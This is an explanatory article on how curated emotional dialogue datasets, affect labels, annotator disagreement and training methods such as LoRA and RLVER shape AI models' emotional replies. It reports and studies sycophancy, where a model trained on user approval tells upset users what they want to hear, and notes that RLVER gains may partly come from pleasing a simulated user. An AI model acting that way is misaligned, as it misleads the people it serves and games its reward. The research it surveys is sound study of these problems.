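# How curated emotional dialogue and affect data shape the emotional responses of AI models

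## Emotional responses in language models and the data that shape them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from examples. Many of those examples come from people who are grieving, ashamed, furious or relieved, or from people answering them. A model's emotional response is anything it writes or does in situations that involve feelings. How it responds to an upset user depends heavily on which examples its developers chose and how they processed those examples.

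Suppose a student types, "I failed my exam and everyone is disappointed in me." One model replies that most universities allow resits and that the student should check the registration deadline. Another replies that failing after so much work must hurt, and asks what the last few days have been like. A third replies that the exam was obviously unfair, the student did nothing wrong, and the family should be ashamed.

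The same underlying model could produce any of these replies. Further training on help-desk transcripts would make the flat reply more likely, and training on supportive conversations would favour the soothing one. A developer who rewarded the model for approval from upset users might well get the third, since people who are hurting often like to hear that they are right. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly contrasts a blunt and a warm reply to a user who is panicking about a presentation. Both give much the same advice (practise, then rest), but the warm one first acknowledges the stress. Lambert credits the warmth of current assistants largely to training on human preferences.

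Research on computers and emotion is much older than chatbots. Picard (1997) named the field in *Affective Computing* and defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". She wanted computers to express emotions as well as recognise them, but detection got most of the attention for a long time. In *A Review of Affective Generation Models*, Nie and Zhan (2022) noted repeated reviews of emotion recognition but no critical review of systems that generate emotional behaviour. *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that before large language models, researchers typically fine-tuned a smaller model on a labelled dataset for each task. A model that can hold a conversation responds to emotions as well as detecting them, and *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (2026) lists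 computational empathy as a separate category from emotion recognition.

### Recognising, responding and expressing

"Emotional response" covers three behaviours. The first is recognising the user's emotion, for example by telling shame from anger. The second is responding to it with a reply that suits someone in that state. The third is expressing emotion as the model's own, as in "I'm so sorry" or "I'm happy to help". Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) links such expressions to internal patterns that influence how the company's Claude model behaves, but leaves open whether the model feels anything.

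A model that is good at one of these may not be good at the others. The best evidence comes from *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 480 items in Chinese and English. Some items had correct answers, such as naming the emotion in a scene or judging how serious a crisis was. Others called for open-ended dialogue, which the researchers scored by comparing two models' replies at a time and converting the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

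| Model | Items with correct answers (Chinese / English) | Rank in emotional dialogue, of nine (Chinese / English) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.0% / 53.8% | 9th / 8th |
| Kimi-k2 | 51.8% / 46.9% | 2nd / 1st |

GPT-5 also beat Kimi-k2 at plain emotion recognition, by 60.3% to 47.5% in English. In English dialogue, however, GPT-5 won only 1.43% of its comparisons with Kimi-k2, excluding draws. One scenario may help explain this result. A woman had cooked an anniversary dinner, and her husband came home late with no gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then moved on to communication frameworks and a list of options. Doubao, a Chinese model that topped the Chinese dialogue ranking despite a middling recognition score, named the hurt she had not expressed.

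Responding to emotions takes more than one skill. GPT-5 had the second-highest English rating for helping users regulate their emotions and the lowest for sounding natural. Lv and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences causes this imbalance, but they did not test this by varying the training data and only compared finished models. The models date from 2025, so newer versions may rank differently.

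Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, looked for the same gap inside one small model, Llama-3.2-3B. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the emotion of a described situation from the model's internal activations. It picked the right one of ten emotions 63.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a classifier given only the words. So the model encodes something about emotion beyond vocabulary, though the 9-point margin is modest.

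The researchers then measured how closely the user's message and the model's reply each matched the internal pattern for the user's emotion. On average, the match fell from 0.239 for the message to 0.125 for the reply. It fell most for furious users and rose slightly for grateful ones. This is limited evidence of poor empathy, because a good reply to a furious person should not itself be furious, and the instructions told the model to act as a medical assistant and reply in no more than a sentence or two. The experiment does show that information about an emotion can be present in the model without carrying over into the reply.

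It is also plausible that a model can write well-liked replies while recognizing emotions poorly. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 written by people. One sequence of moves, drawn from a set that includes validating the feeling and paraphrasing the situation, fitted 83–90% of the model replies. They suggest that this template is why people rate the models as more empathic than human writers. A writer can follow most of such a template without knowing exactly what the other person feels, and models often fail to identify those feelings accurately. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), without worked examples, no model scored above 0.4 on either of two measures of agreement with people's self-reported emotions.

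A voice assistant responds with its tone as well as its words, and one can be empathetic when the other is not. On *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a test of Mandarin voice models, Qwen3-Omni's words counted as empathetic in 98.8% of replies and its tone of voice in 40.6%.

How a model describes its own feelings can also differ from how well it understands emotions. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-4o outscored people, including those with psychology training, on a test of understanding emotions in social situations, but language models scored well below people on a questionnaire about their own empathic feelings. The paper attributes the gap to a lack of genuine emotional experience. Training could explain it equally well, because the questionnaire records how a model describes itself, and developers shape that description regardless of how well the model can help a distressed user.

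### The stages at which emotional data enter

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. Nobody has to add emotional material deliberately for the model to learn about emotions. As Anthropic points out, an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model needs some grasp of how feelings affect what people write in order to predict it well.

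A model at this point continues documents rather than answering questions. Lambert shows a pretrained Llama model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gives the name, then continues with unrelated facts and scraps of web text. Given the student's message, such a model might continue the complaint or write a stranger's reply, which could be kind or cruel.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the assistant. If they are right, much of an assistant's emotional repertoire comes from ordinary human writing, and the later data mostly select from it. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary of the argument, says that the argument may apply less well as companies put more resources into later training. It also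 says that Anthropic trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, so this selection is partly deliberate.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers show the model example messages paired with good replies, and it learns to imitate the replies word by word. A dataset of supportive conversations therefore directly shapes how the model responds. If every reply to a sad message in the dataset opens by naming the feeling, the model will tend to open that way too.

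Preference training replaces the single example answer with a comparison between replies. A rater might see the soothing and the flat reply to the student and choose the soothing one. In the standard version, developers train a reward model on many such choices to predict how much raters would like a reply, then adjust the language model towards replies that score well. Lambert stresses that, unlike fine-tuning, preference training applies its signal to the whole response and teaches the model what to avoid as well as what to produce. However, the reward is only a proxy for what developers want, and a model can overfit to it. If raters prefer agreement when they are upset, the reward model learns to score agreement highly.

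Reinforcement learning is the method that usually does this adjusting: the model writes its own replies, receives a score for them, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The score need not come from human ratings. For mathematics it can come from checking the answer, but nobody has an answer key for comfort. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used a simulated user instead, a second language model with a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply the simulator updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and the reward for the conversation is the final score divided by 100:

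r = e_T / 100

Here e_T is the simulated user's emotion score after the last turn. This training raised Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on the Sentient Benchmark, a test of emotional support. But the benchmark uses the same kind of simulated user, by default run on the same model as the simulator used in training, so some of the gain may come from learning to please that simulator. The trained model's score on everyday chat outside emotional topics rose less, from 37.8 to 62.1. In the method's full name, "verifiable" means that the score follows from the simulator's explicit reasoning steps, not that anyone checked whether a real person felt better.

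### Low-rank adaptation

Retraining every parameter of a large model is expensive, and emotional datasets are tiny beside pretraining text. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* calls it seemingly wasteful to update a terabit of weights with a megabit or gigabit of data. The leading shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. With the symbols simplified, *BaLoRA* (2026) gives the output of one adapted layer as

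y = W₀x + BAx

where x is the layer's input and W₀ is the frozen matrix of weights, with k rows and d columns. A has r rows and d columns, and B has k rows and r columns. The rank r is a small number that the researcher picks. Training usually starts with B at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before, and only A and B change from then on. Afterwards the researcher can add BA into W₀, and the adapted model runs at no extra cost.

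A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. With r = 16, A and B together hold about 131,000, less than 1% of that. On GPT-3, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning. This reduction makes experiments on emotional data feasible for university groups, who can train a warm version and a neutral version of one model and compare them.

It is less clear how far such results apply to commercial assistants. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, reports that a well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. However, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. Two models can therefore score the same on a benchmark but differ in ways it does not test.

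### Five operations of curation

Curation means changing what a model learns by changing its training examples. It comes down to five operations:

- Collecting: choosing where examples come from, such as paid volunteers, counselling records or chatbot logs.
- Labelling: attaching a judgement to an example, such as "ashamed" or "supportive reply".
- Filtering: removing examples that are broken, harmful or unlike the behaviour the developer wants.
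- Rewriting: keeping the situation and changing the wording, often with another language model doing the writing.
- Weighting: deciding how much each kind of example counts, for instance by fixing its share of the dataset.

Most projects combine several. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, started from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. They cleaned and balanced the collection, which left 15,870 conversations, and labelled these by subject. One copy kept the original replies, a second had every reply rewritten in a warm tone, and a third had replies rewritten in a tone that depended on the subject.

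For a second, smaller dataset of 4,803 examples, they set the share of each tone by hand, based on where earlier attempts had gone wrong. Mathematics, logic and law got a direct tone (39.6% of examples), medical and safety questions a professional one (29.1%), and questions likely to draw flattery from a model a firm one (14.6%). Only the emotional support examples (16.7%) got a warm tone, so most of the dataset taught the model when not to be warm.

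### Sycophancy and distribution shift

Sycophancy is affirming what a user believes or wants to hear, whether or not it is right. The third reply to the student is sycophantic because it calls the exam unfair when the model has no information about it. The second reply is warm without being sycophantic because it accepts that the student is hurt and takes no position on whose fault the failure was. Warmth and sycophancy are easy to confuse in practice. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that training for warmth increased sycophancy, but Shi and colleagues dispute that reading.

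Telling a model not to flatter users is not enough to stop it. Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts (instructions a developer places before a conversation), including one that explicitly warned against sycophancy. On 900 forced-choice questions, even with the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89.0% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 77.2%. The researchers turned to training data partly because of these results.

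Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data developers use to fine-tune a model and the tasks they later test it on. ShareGPT consists of long, multi-turn conversations, while common accuracy tests use single questions of fact or reasoning. This difference alone can make a model perform worse on those tests after fine-tuning.

This complicates any experiment on tone. If a model loses accuracy after a researcher fine-tunes it on conversations rewritten to be warmer, the cause could be the warmth, the kind of text the model last trained on, or both. To separate these effects, the researcher needs to fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same conversations in their original wording. If that copy loses as much accuracy, warmth cannot be the whole explanation.

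## Affect labels and disagreement between annotators

An affect label records a judgement about which emotion a piece of text expresses, in a form a program can use. Sorting conversations by emotion and teaching a model to recognise emotions both require such labels. Annotators, the people or models that supply the labels, usually follow one of two schemes.

Annotators using a categorical scheme choose from a list of emotion words. Many lists start from the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions (joy, anger, fear, sadness, disgust and surprise) or from Robert Plutchik's eight, which add anticipation and trust. In a dimensional scheme, they instead rate the text on numerical scales, most often valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is).

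Category labels lose information about how strong a feeling is and whether it is mixed with others. Mild irritation and fury can both be labeled "anger", and a short list may force annotators to choose between feelings that occur together. Scales keep the intensity but can give nearly the same scores to feelings that call for different replies, such as fear and anger, because both are unpleasant and activated.

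*Context Unlocks Emotions* (2023), an audit of emotion datasets, notes that annotators labelled the comment "I'm not crying, you're crying" as annoyance and suggests that sadness, grief or embarrassment would also fit. People often write the phrase as a joke after something has moved them, and none of those labels covers that use. On scales from −1 to 1, an annotator who imagines a quarrel might rate valence at −0.6 and arousal at 0.7, while one who imagines a touching video might rate them at 0.5 and 0.4. The averages, −0.05 and 0.55, match neither interpretation, because they describe someone fairly agitated who feels neither good nor bad.

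### GoEmotions and its successors

The crying comment comes from GoEmotions, a dataset that researchers still reanalyse and borrow from in 2026. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) built it from an archive of English Reddit comments from 2005 to January 2019. They removed offensive comments but kept those that were only vulgar, because they considered them central to learning about negative emotions. They then used a small model, trained on 2,200 pilot examples, to predict the emotion of each remaining comment, so that they could remove some comments with the most common emotions. Admiration was still 30 times as frequent as grief in the final 58,009 comments.

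The team knew of no research that had identified the main emotion categories for text, so they took candidates from studies of video and speech and revised the list over two pilot rounds. They dropped boredom and calmness, among others, because raters rarely chose them or could not agree on them. They added relief and remorse, which raters had suggested or which appeared in the comments. The final list has 27 emotions plus "neutral".

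Three raters labelled each comment, and two more joined when no two of the three agreed on any emotion. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India. They saw each comment without the forum it came from or the post it answered. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of comments, and at least three did for 31%. A classifier trained on these labels reached an average F1 of 0.46, with 0.86 on gratitude and 0 on grief. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds.

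In a later audit covered by The Next Web (2022), Surge AI asked its workers whether the original GoEmotions labels on 1,000 random comments were reasonable, and they found strong errors in 308. Raters had labelled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love. Surge sells data labelling and used the audit to promote its own workforce, so 31% is not an independent error rate, but many of the labels it cited are hard to defend. *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that human evaluators preferred GPT-4's labels to the original GoEmotions labels 66.4% of the time.

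Missing context, as well as carelessness, may explain some of the disagreement between annotators. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites an earlier analysis that found more labels fit GoEmotions comments when the context was missing. Without the thread, an annotator has to guess which of several reasonable readings the writer meant.

Newer datasets have changed the design. BRIGHTER (2025) collected between 5 and 30 ratings for each of its 5,655 English texts, and each annotator scored all six emotions from 0 to 3, so the data record both mixed emotions and their intensity. In *EmplifAI*, She, Pereira and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual order by giving Japanese crowd workers an emotion and asking for a medical situation to match. Others then wrote short patient-supporter dialogues about it. The dataset has ten situations for each of the 28 GoEmotions labels, so grief has as many as admiration. Other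 projects use language models to do the labelling. For app reviews, *What About Emotions?* (2025) found only moderate agreement between model and human labels, at 0.56 to 0.62.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who label at random will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two annotators sort 100 messages into "sad" and "not sad":

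| | B: sad | B: not sad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sad | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| A: not sad | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Suppose two annotators label 100 messages as sad or not sad. They agree on 80, so their observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.80. Each labels 30% of the messages sad, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. In GoEmotions, kappa ranges from 0.095 for grief to 0.749 for gratitude, which writers tend to express with "thanks".

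Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates. If two annotators each label only two of the 100 messages sad, and they pick different ones, they agree on 96% of messages. The agreement expected by chance is 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02.

Kappa also assumes that each item has exactly one label, which suits emotions badly. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, Ohman and Koufakou (2026) had three research assistants label 1,677 sentences of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* with up to three emotions each. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, values that most researchers would dismiss as unusable. But the two annotators who did most of the labeling chose the same first emotion for 42% of sentences and had at least one emotion in common for 62%.

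The third annotator labelled only 184 sentences. When the researchers counted her blanks as "no emotion", her F1 agreement with each colleague was about 0.08. On the sentences she did label, it was nearly 0.4. Part of that increase comes from which sentences she labelled, since the other two annotators also agreed with each other more often on them.

*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) re-examines the disagreement in these records and in those of BRIGHTER and GoEmotions. Some of it came from overlap between categories. When one Hemingway annotator chose anger, another chose disgust 2.4 times as often as her usual rate would predict. Some came from habit. Most GoEmotions raters used about as many labels as their peers, but one averaged almost two more per comment. In BRIGHTER, annotators disagreed far more about whether fear was present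 than about whether anger was. Once they had recognised an emotion, their disagreement about its strength varied much less between emotions. A single agreement score combines all of these cases, though they call for different remedies. Clearer definitions might help with a disputed boundary between categories but would do nothing about blank answers.

### Majority votes and soft labels

Most projects reduce disagreement to a single hard label by majority vote. A soft label keeps the spread, usually as the share of annotators who chose each emotion:

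pₖ = annotators who chose emotion k / annotators who labelled the item

If three of five annotators read the crying comment as amusement and two read it as sadness, a majority vote gives amusement a value of 1 and sadness 0, while a soft label gives them 0.6 and 0.4.

The difference matters because of how a classifier learns. For each emotion, training lowers the cross-entropy loss

L = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

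where p is the label and q is the probability that the model predicts. For a given p, the loss is lowest when q equals p. Hard labels therefore push the model towards certainty that the writer is amused, as though nobody had read the comment differently. Soft labels push it towards 60% and 40%, and a chatbot that used those estimates could choose a reply that suits either reading.

In their Hemingway experiments, Ohman and Koufakou found that hard labels could give better F1 scores, while soft labels gave predictions closer to the actual spread of annotators' opinions. That makes sense, because F1 is calculated from yes-or-no predictions for each emotion, so expressing uncertainty accurately doesn't raise the score. But their hard labels counted an emotion as present if even one annotator chose it, so the result is weak evidence about majority voting.

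Soft labels still lose information. Suppose three annotators can each choose more than one emotion, and two choose fear while one chooses anticipation. The annotator who chose anticipation may also have chosen fear, having read both feelings in the text, or may be the third annotator, who read the text differently from the other two. The vote shares are the same in both cases, so a researcher needs the individual answers to tell them apart. Demszky and colleagues released these answers for GoEmotions.

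The spread also has to come from annotators who differ. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) reports that five human raters disagreed on 72.6% of utterances in EmotionLines, a set of dialogues from the television series *Friends* and from a messaging app. Five samples from GPT-5.4-mini disagreed on 12.5% of utterances in another dialogue collection. Because the texts differ, the gap only suggests that repeated samples from one model are a poor substitute for several human raters.

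### Whether expressions reveal emotions

High agreement shows that annotators read a text alike. It does not show that the writer felt what they read. The best-known version of this objection concerns faces, and comes from Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Inferring an emotion from a facial expression is justified only if people who feel that emotion usually make that face, seldom make it otherwise, and do so across situations and cultures.
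2. People often do not make the expected face. Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but much of the time they do something else.
3. The same face goes with other states. People also scowl when they concentrate.
4. The link between face and feeling varies with the situation and the culture.
5. Many studies that found strong agreement used posed faces and a short list of emotion words to choose from, which steers people towards the expected answer.

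It follows that a face on its own is weak evidence of what someone feels.

Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) replied in *Mapping the Passions* that much of this evidence comes from tests of six stereotyped expressions, and that a richer set of categories with blends between them captures far more. Cowen also co-wrote *GoEmotions*, which cites work distinguishing 28 emotions in facial expressions and 24 in short vocal sounds. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used a classifier on some six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 facial expressions tended to occur in similar contexts around the world. These findings are good reasons to think that expressions carry information, but they answer the objection only in part, because a classifier trained on people's judgements of faces reproduces those judgements, and a fitting context is no substitute for a person's report of what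 they felt.

Another reply is to claim only that the labels record perceived emotion. Demszky and colleagues asked raters for the emotion the writer *expressed*, and a dataset of these judgments can be sound as long as nobody treats it as a record of what writers felt. Chatbot developers are tempted to treat it that way because they want the model to respond to what the person feels.

The objection applies less to text that names a feeling and its cause. "I'm scared about the scan" leaves little to infer. It applies more when writers are less explicit. Few words mark grief or nervousness in GoEmotions, and raters agreed least on those two. With sarcasm, as in the cold McDonald's example, the words express a feeling the writer doesn't have. She and her colleagues add that Ekman's categories suit text less well because they come from studies of faces. Labels for gratitude are therefore probably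 fairly reliable, and labels for grief much less so. *Fluent but Unfeeling* found that models matched people's self-reported emotions poorly, which is a reason to be cautious about the other labels.

### Annotators' culture and language

Surge blamed many of the GoEmotions errors on raters unfamiliar with American slang and politics. Raters had marked "daaaaaamn girl!" as anger and "KAMALA 2020!!!!!!" as neutral. Demszky and colleagues had cited earlier research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotion along largely the same dimensions, but that research concerned tone of voice, so it is weak evidence about how raters read Reddit jokes. Surge's explanation is plausible for these examples but untested. A test would have raters from India and the United States label the same comments independently, whereas Surge's workers judged existing labels.

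Annotators with similar backgrounds can still label emotions differently. The three Hemingway annotators were all women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers, and students of language technology or a related field. One never combined anger with joy, while another combined them more often than expected by chance.

Translating emotion labels can change what they mean. Two native speakers translated the GoEmotions list into Japanese for EmplifAI. "Annoyance" became *meiwaku*, which is closer to a nuisance or the trouble one person causes another, and "amusement" became *goraku*, or entertainment. "Neutral" became *heisei*, which means calm, although the GoEmotions team had removed calmness from their list. When five language models guessed the intended emotion of each dialogue, they scored at least 0.83 on a similarity measure that gives credit for near misses, but only 0.36 to 0.59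 on a stricter one.

Even within English, the same emotion word can mean different things in different datasets. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained one model with separate outputs for GoEmotions, BRIGHTER and XED (a collection of film subtitles), and ran it on 2,765 texts. The BRIGHTER output marked 70.8% of the texts as fearful, and the GoEmotions output marked 7.6%. The two ranked the texts similarly by fear (rank correlation 0.897), so much of the gap comes from how common fear was in each training set, which a developer can correct for. For surprise, the XED and BRIGHTER rankings differed so much (rank correlation 0.329) that adjusting thresholds would not reconcile them. On two collections of tweets, the classifiers trained on these datasets gave opposite results for which collection showed more surprise.

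### From labels to replies

Developers can use labels to steer a model's replies in several ways. They can give the model a target emotion or tone along with the conversation. They can also filter out training examples or draft replies with the wrong emotion, though the result depends on the dataset that supplies the labels. On the texts above, a filter for fear would keep nine times as much material with BRIGHTER's labels as with those of GoEmotions. Finally, developers can use labels as a reward, as in *RLVER*, where the model was rewarded according to a simulated user's emotion score.

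Jin, Ge and Tian (2026), in *EmoStance*, use labels as both condition and filter. They started from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of short conversations about emotional situations, and had four language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4) annotate 99,556 utterances. For each one, every model picked one of 136 emoji and gave its confidence from 1 to 5. The soft label weights each vote by confidence:

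q(e) = summed confidence of the votes for emoji e / summed confidence of all four votes

If two models choose a hug with confidence 5 and 4, a third chooses a sad face with 4, and a fourth chooses folded hands with 3, the confidence scores add up to 16. The hug then gets 9/16, or 0.56, the sad face gets 0.25, and the folded hands get 0.19.

The researchers then grouped emoji that occur in similar contexts, or that annotators pick for the same utterances, into nine unnamed regions. A predictor uses the conversation so far to estimate which mixture of regions the next reply should express. A small network converts this estimate into vectors that precede the conversation in the input to Mistral-7B, an open model whose weights stay fixed. No emoji appear in the output. The system can also draft four replies and keep the one whose estimated mixture is closest to the target, which takes about four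 times the computing time. Here, using soft labels instead of the single top-scoring region raised the predictor's F1 from 0.307 to 0.326.

Two audits of the emoji labels gave very different results. In the first, three people judged whether a model's emoji were reasonable, and they accepted nearly all of the 1,297 labels. All three gave the same verdict 95.53% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for more than two annotators, was only 0.068 because almost every verdict was "reasonable". In the second, three people chose emoji for 120 utterances themselves. They never all picked the same one, and in 67.5% of cases they picked three different ones. Agreeing that a label is reasonable is evidently much easier than choosing the same label independently. Grouping the emoji into regions roughly halved the measured difference between the human and model answers,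 outperforming 1,000 random groupings, so some of the disagreement was about which symbol to use more than about tone.

Twenty people made 800 judgements comparing EmoStance's replies with those of seven other systems. Excluding ties and cases where neither reply was good, they preferred EmoStance 62.2% of the time. After correction for multiple comparisons, the preference was statistically significant against only two of the seven systems, both older designs rebuilt on the same model. People preferred EmoStance to plain Mistral-7B 54.4% of the time and to a version that used preference training grounded in emotion 58.1% of the time, but both results are compatible with no difference.

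In an ablation, the full system won 85.7% of decisive comparisons against a copy with its control vector set to zero. Plain Mistral-7B did far better than that copy, so zeroing the vector probably damages a system that depends on it, and the figure overstates what the labels add. Evaluators most clearly preferred EmoStance for replying to the specifics of the conversation (75.9%) and for making the speaker seem heard (73.5%). It won 56.0% on whether the emotion was appropriate, which is too close to even to count as a gain, though emotion labels might seem most likely to improve that quality.

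## Empathy and the conversations collected to teach it

Emotion labels can teach a model to recognize that a user is angry, but not how to reply. Researchers who wanted better replies therefore collected whole conversations, and most called the quality they wanted "empathy". The word covers several things, and a dataset can contain many examples of one but few of another.

Psychologists commonly distinguish cognitive empathy (understanding another person's perspective) from emotional empathy (sharing or mirroring the person's feeling). *A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (Welivita and Pu, 2020) summarises work by the neuroscientists Singer and Klimecki that adds compassion, which is concern for someone who is suffering and a wish to help them. Singer and Klimecki recommend compassion because people who lose track of whose emotion they are feeling can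 become distressed themselves.

People often mistake sympathy and agreement for empathy. Sympathy is pity or sorrow for someone in trouble, and it doesn't require understanding their point of view. Agreement means accepting that what someone says is true.

A furious patient in EmplifAI, the Japanese medical dataset that She and colleagues built, complains: "This doctor does not care about my suffering at all." These made-up replies show how the responses differ:

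| Response | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | "It sounds as if you explained how bad it is and got brushed off. What did the doctor say?" |
| Emotional empathy | "That makes me angry too." |
| Compassion | "I don't want you left in pain. Would it help to plan what to ask for next time?" |
| Sympathy | "I'm so sorry you're dealing with this." |
| Agreement | "You're right, that doctor doesn't care." |

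Only the last reply takes a position on the doctor, whom the supporter has never met. But the emotional reply comes close, because sharing the anger suggests that someone deserves it.

All five rows describe what a reply expresses, and a model can express any of these things whether or not it feels anything. For a similar reason, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) studies how words may make someone feel understood and sets aside empathy as a trait of the writer.

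### EmpatheticDialogues

*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, the best-known collection. The researchers suspected that chatbots trained on internet conversations would pick up the callousness found there, so they hired 810 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to create the collection.

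Each worker first chose an emotion word and wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way. The list had 32 words, from "surprised" to "faithful". To keep the emotions balanced, the researchers soon began offering new workers only the three words that had been chosen least often.

Two workers then held two short text chats, swapping roles for the second. In each, the speaker brought up the situation they had described, and the listener replied. Listeners saw neither the emotion word nor the written description, so they had to work out the feeling from the conversation. One speaker reported strange noises in the house at night, and the listener replied, "oh no! That's scary! What do you think it is?"

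The workers produced 24,850 conversations, averaging 4.31 turns and about 15 words per turn. The median worker took part in eight conversations and the average worker in 61, so the busier half of them wrote nearly all of the dataset. The researchers eventually capped the most active workers at 100 conversations and checked samples of their work by hand.

Rashkin and colleagues used the data to train models to play the listener. All of their models had first learned to predict replies in 1.7 billion Reddit conversations. The retrieval models chose a reply from a pool of existing ones, and the generative model wrote its own. Crowdworkers then rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply showed understanding of the speaker's feelings:

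| Model | Reddit training only | Same model, choosing from EmpatheticDialogues replies | Fine-tuned on EmpatheticDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 2.82 | 3.45 | 3.76 |
| Retrieval, using the BERT text encoder | 3.06 | 3.43 | 3.71 |
| Generative | 2.31 | n/a | 3.25 |

Replies written by the human listeners scored 4.19. Two-thirds of the first retrieval model's improvement came from giving it a pool of kinder replies, without further training. The Reddit stage of the generative model's training took two days on 32 graphics processors, and fine-tuning took an hour on one. When a speaker mentioned that someone had come to the door with a gun, the version trained only on Reddit replied that it wasn't sure whether this was a joke. The fine-tuned version wrote, "Oh no! What did you do?"

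Some of the gain in empathy scores probably came from more relevant replies, since a reply that stays on topic is likely to seem more understanding. The generative model's relevance score rose even more, from 2.21 to 3.33. When Kumar and colleagues later had three communication experts answer the same rating questions, the experts' scores for empathy, relevance and fluency overlapped heavily. The experts also agreed less on these questions than on those from three other rating schemes.

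Another experiment raises doubts about how much the emotion labels contributed. Rashkin and colleagues ran a classifier on each conversation and put the emotion it predicted, such as "proud", at the start of the model's input. This raised the BERT model's empathy score from 3.71 to 3.93. Adding a predicted topic instead, from a classifier trained on newsgroup posts, raised the score from 3.71 to 4.03. The two results are too close to rank, but the emotion label was clearly no better than a topic label with no obvious connection to feelings. Neither label helped the generative model.

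### Short and generic replies

Flaws in EmpatheticDialogues affected much of the field because so many researchers used it. The review *Empathetic Conversational Systems* (2022) found 26 studies that had used it directly or indirectly for evaluation, and researchers later fine-tuned newer models on it to see what else the training changes.

Debnath and Conlan (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of EmpatheticDialogues as a Corpus for Empathetic Engagement*, found that listeners averaged 11.6 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, compared with 18.8 for speakers. In DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations from websites for English learners, the two sides averaged 15.0 and 14.4. Conversations in EmpatheticDialogues were also little more than half as long as those in DailyDialog. Since a model trained on EmpatheticDialogues always takes the listener's role, it learns from the less involved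 side of a brief exchange.

The sameness of listeners' replies is a bigger problem than their brevity, because people often want a listener to say little. Rashkin and colleagues' word counts show that listeners' three most common content words were "that's", "great" and "good" whether the speaker was proud, confident, joyful or content. Sad and devastated speakers both mostly got "sorry", "oh" and "hear". A model can imitate this with a few stock phrases. Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems*, surveyed 21 systems after complaints of generic replies and found several weaknesses in how researchers evaluate them.

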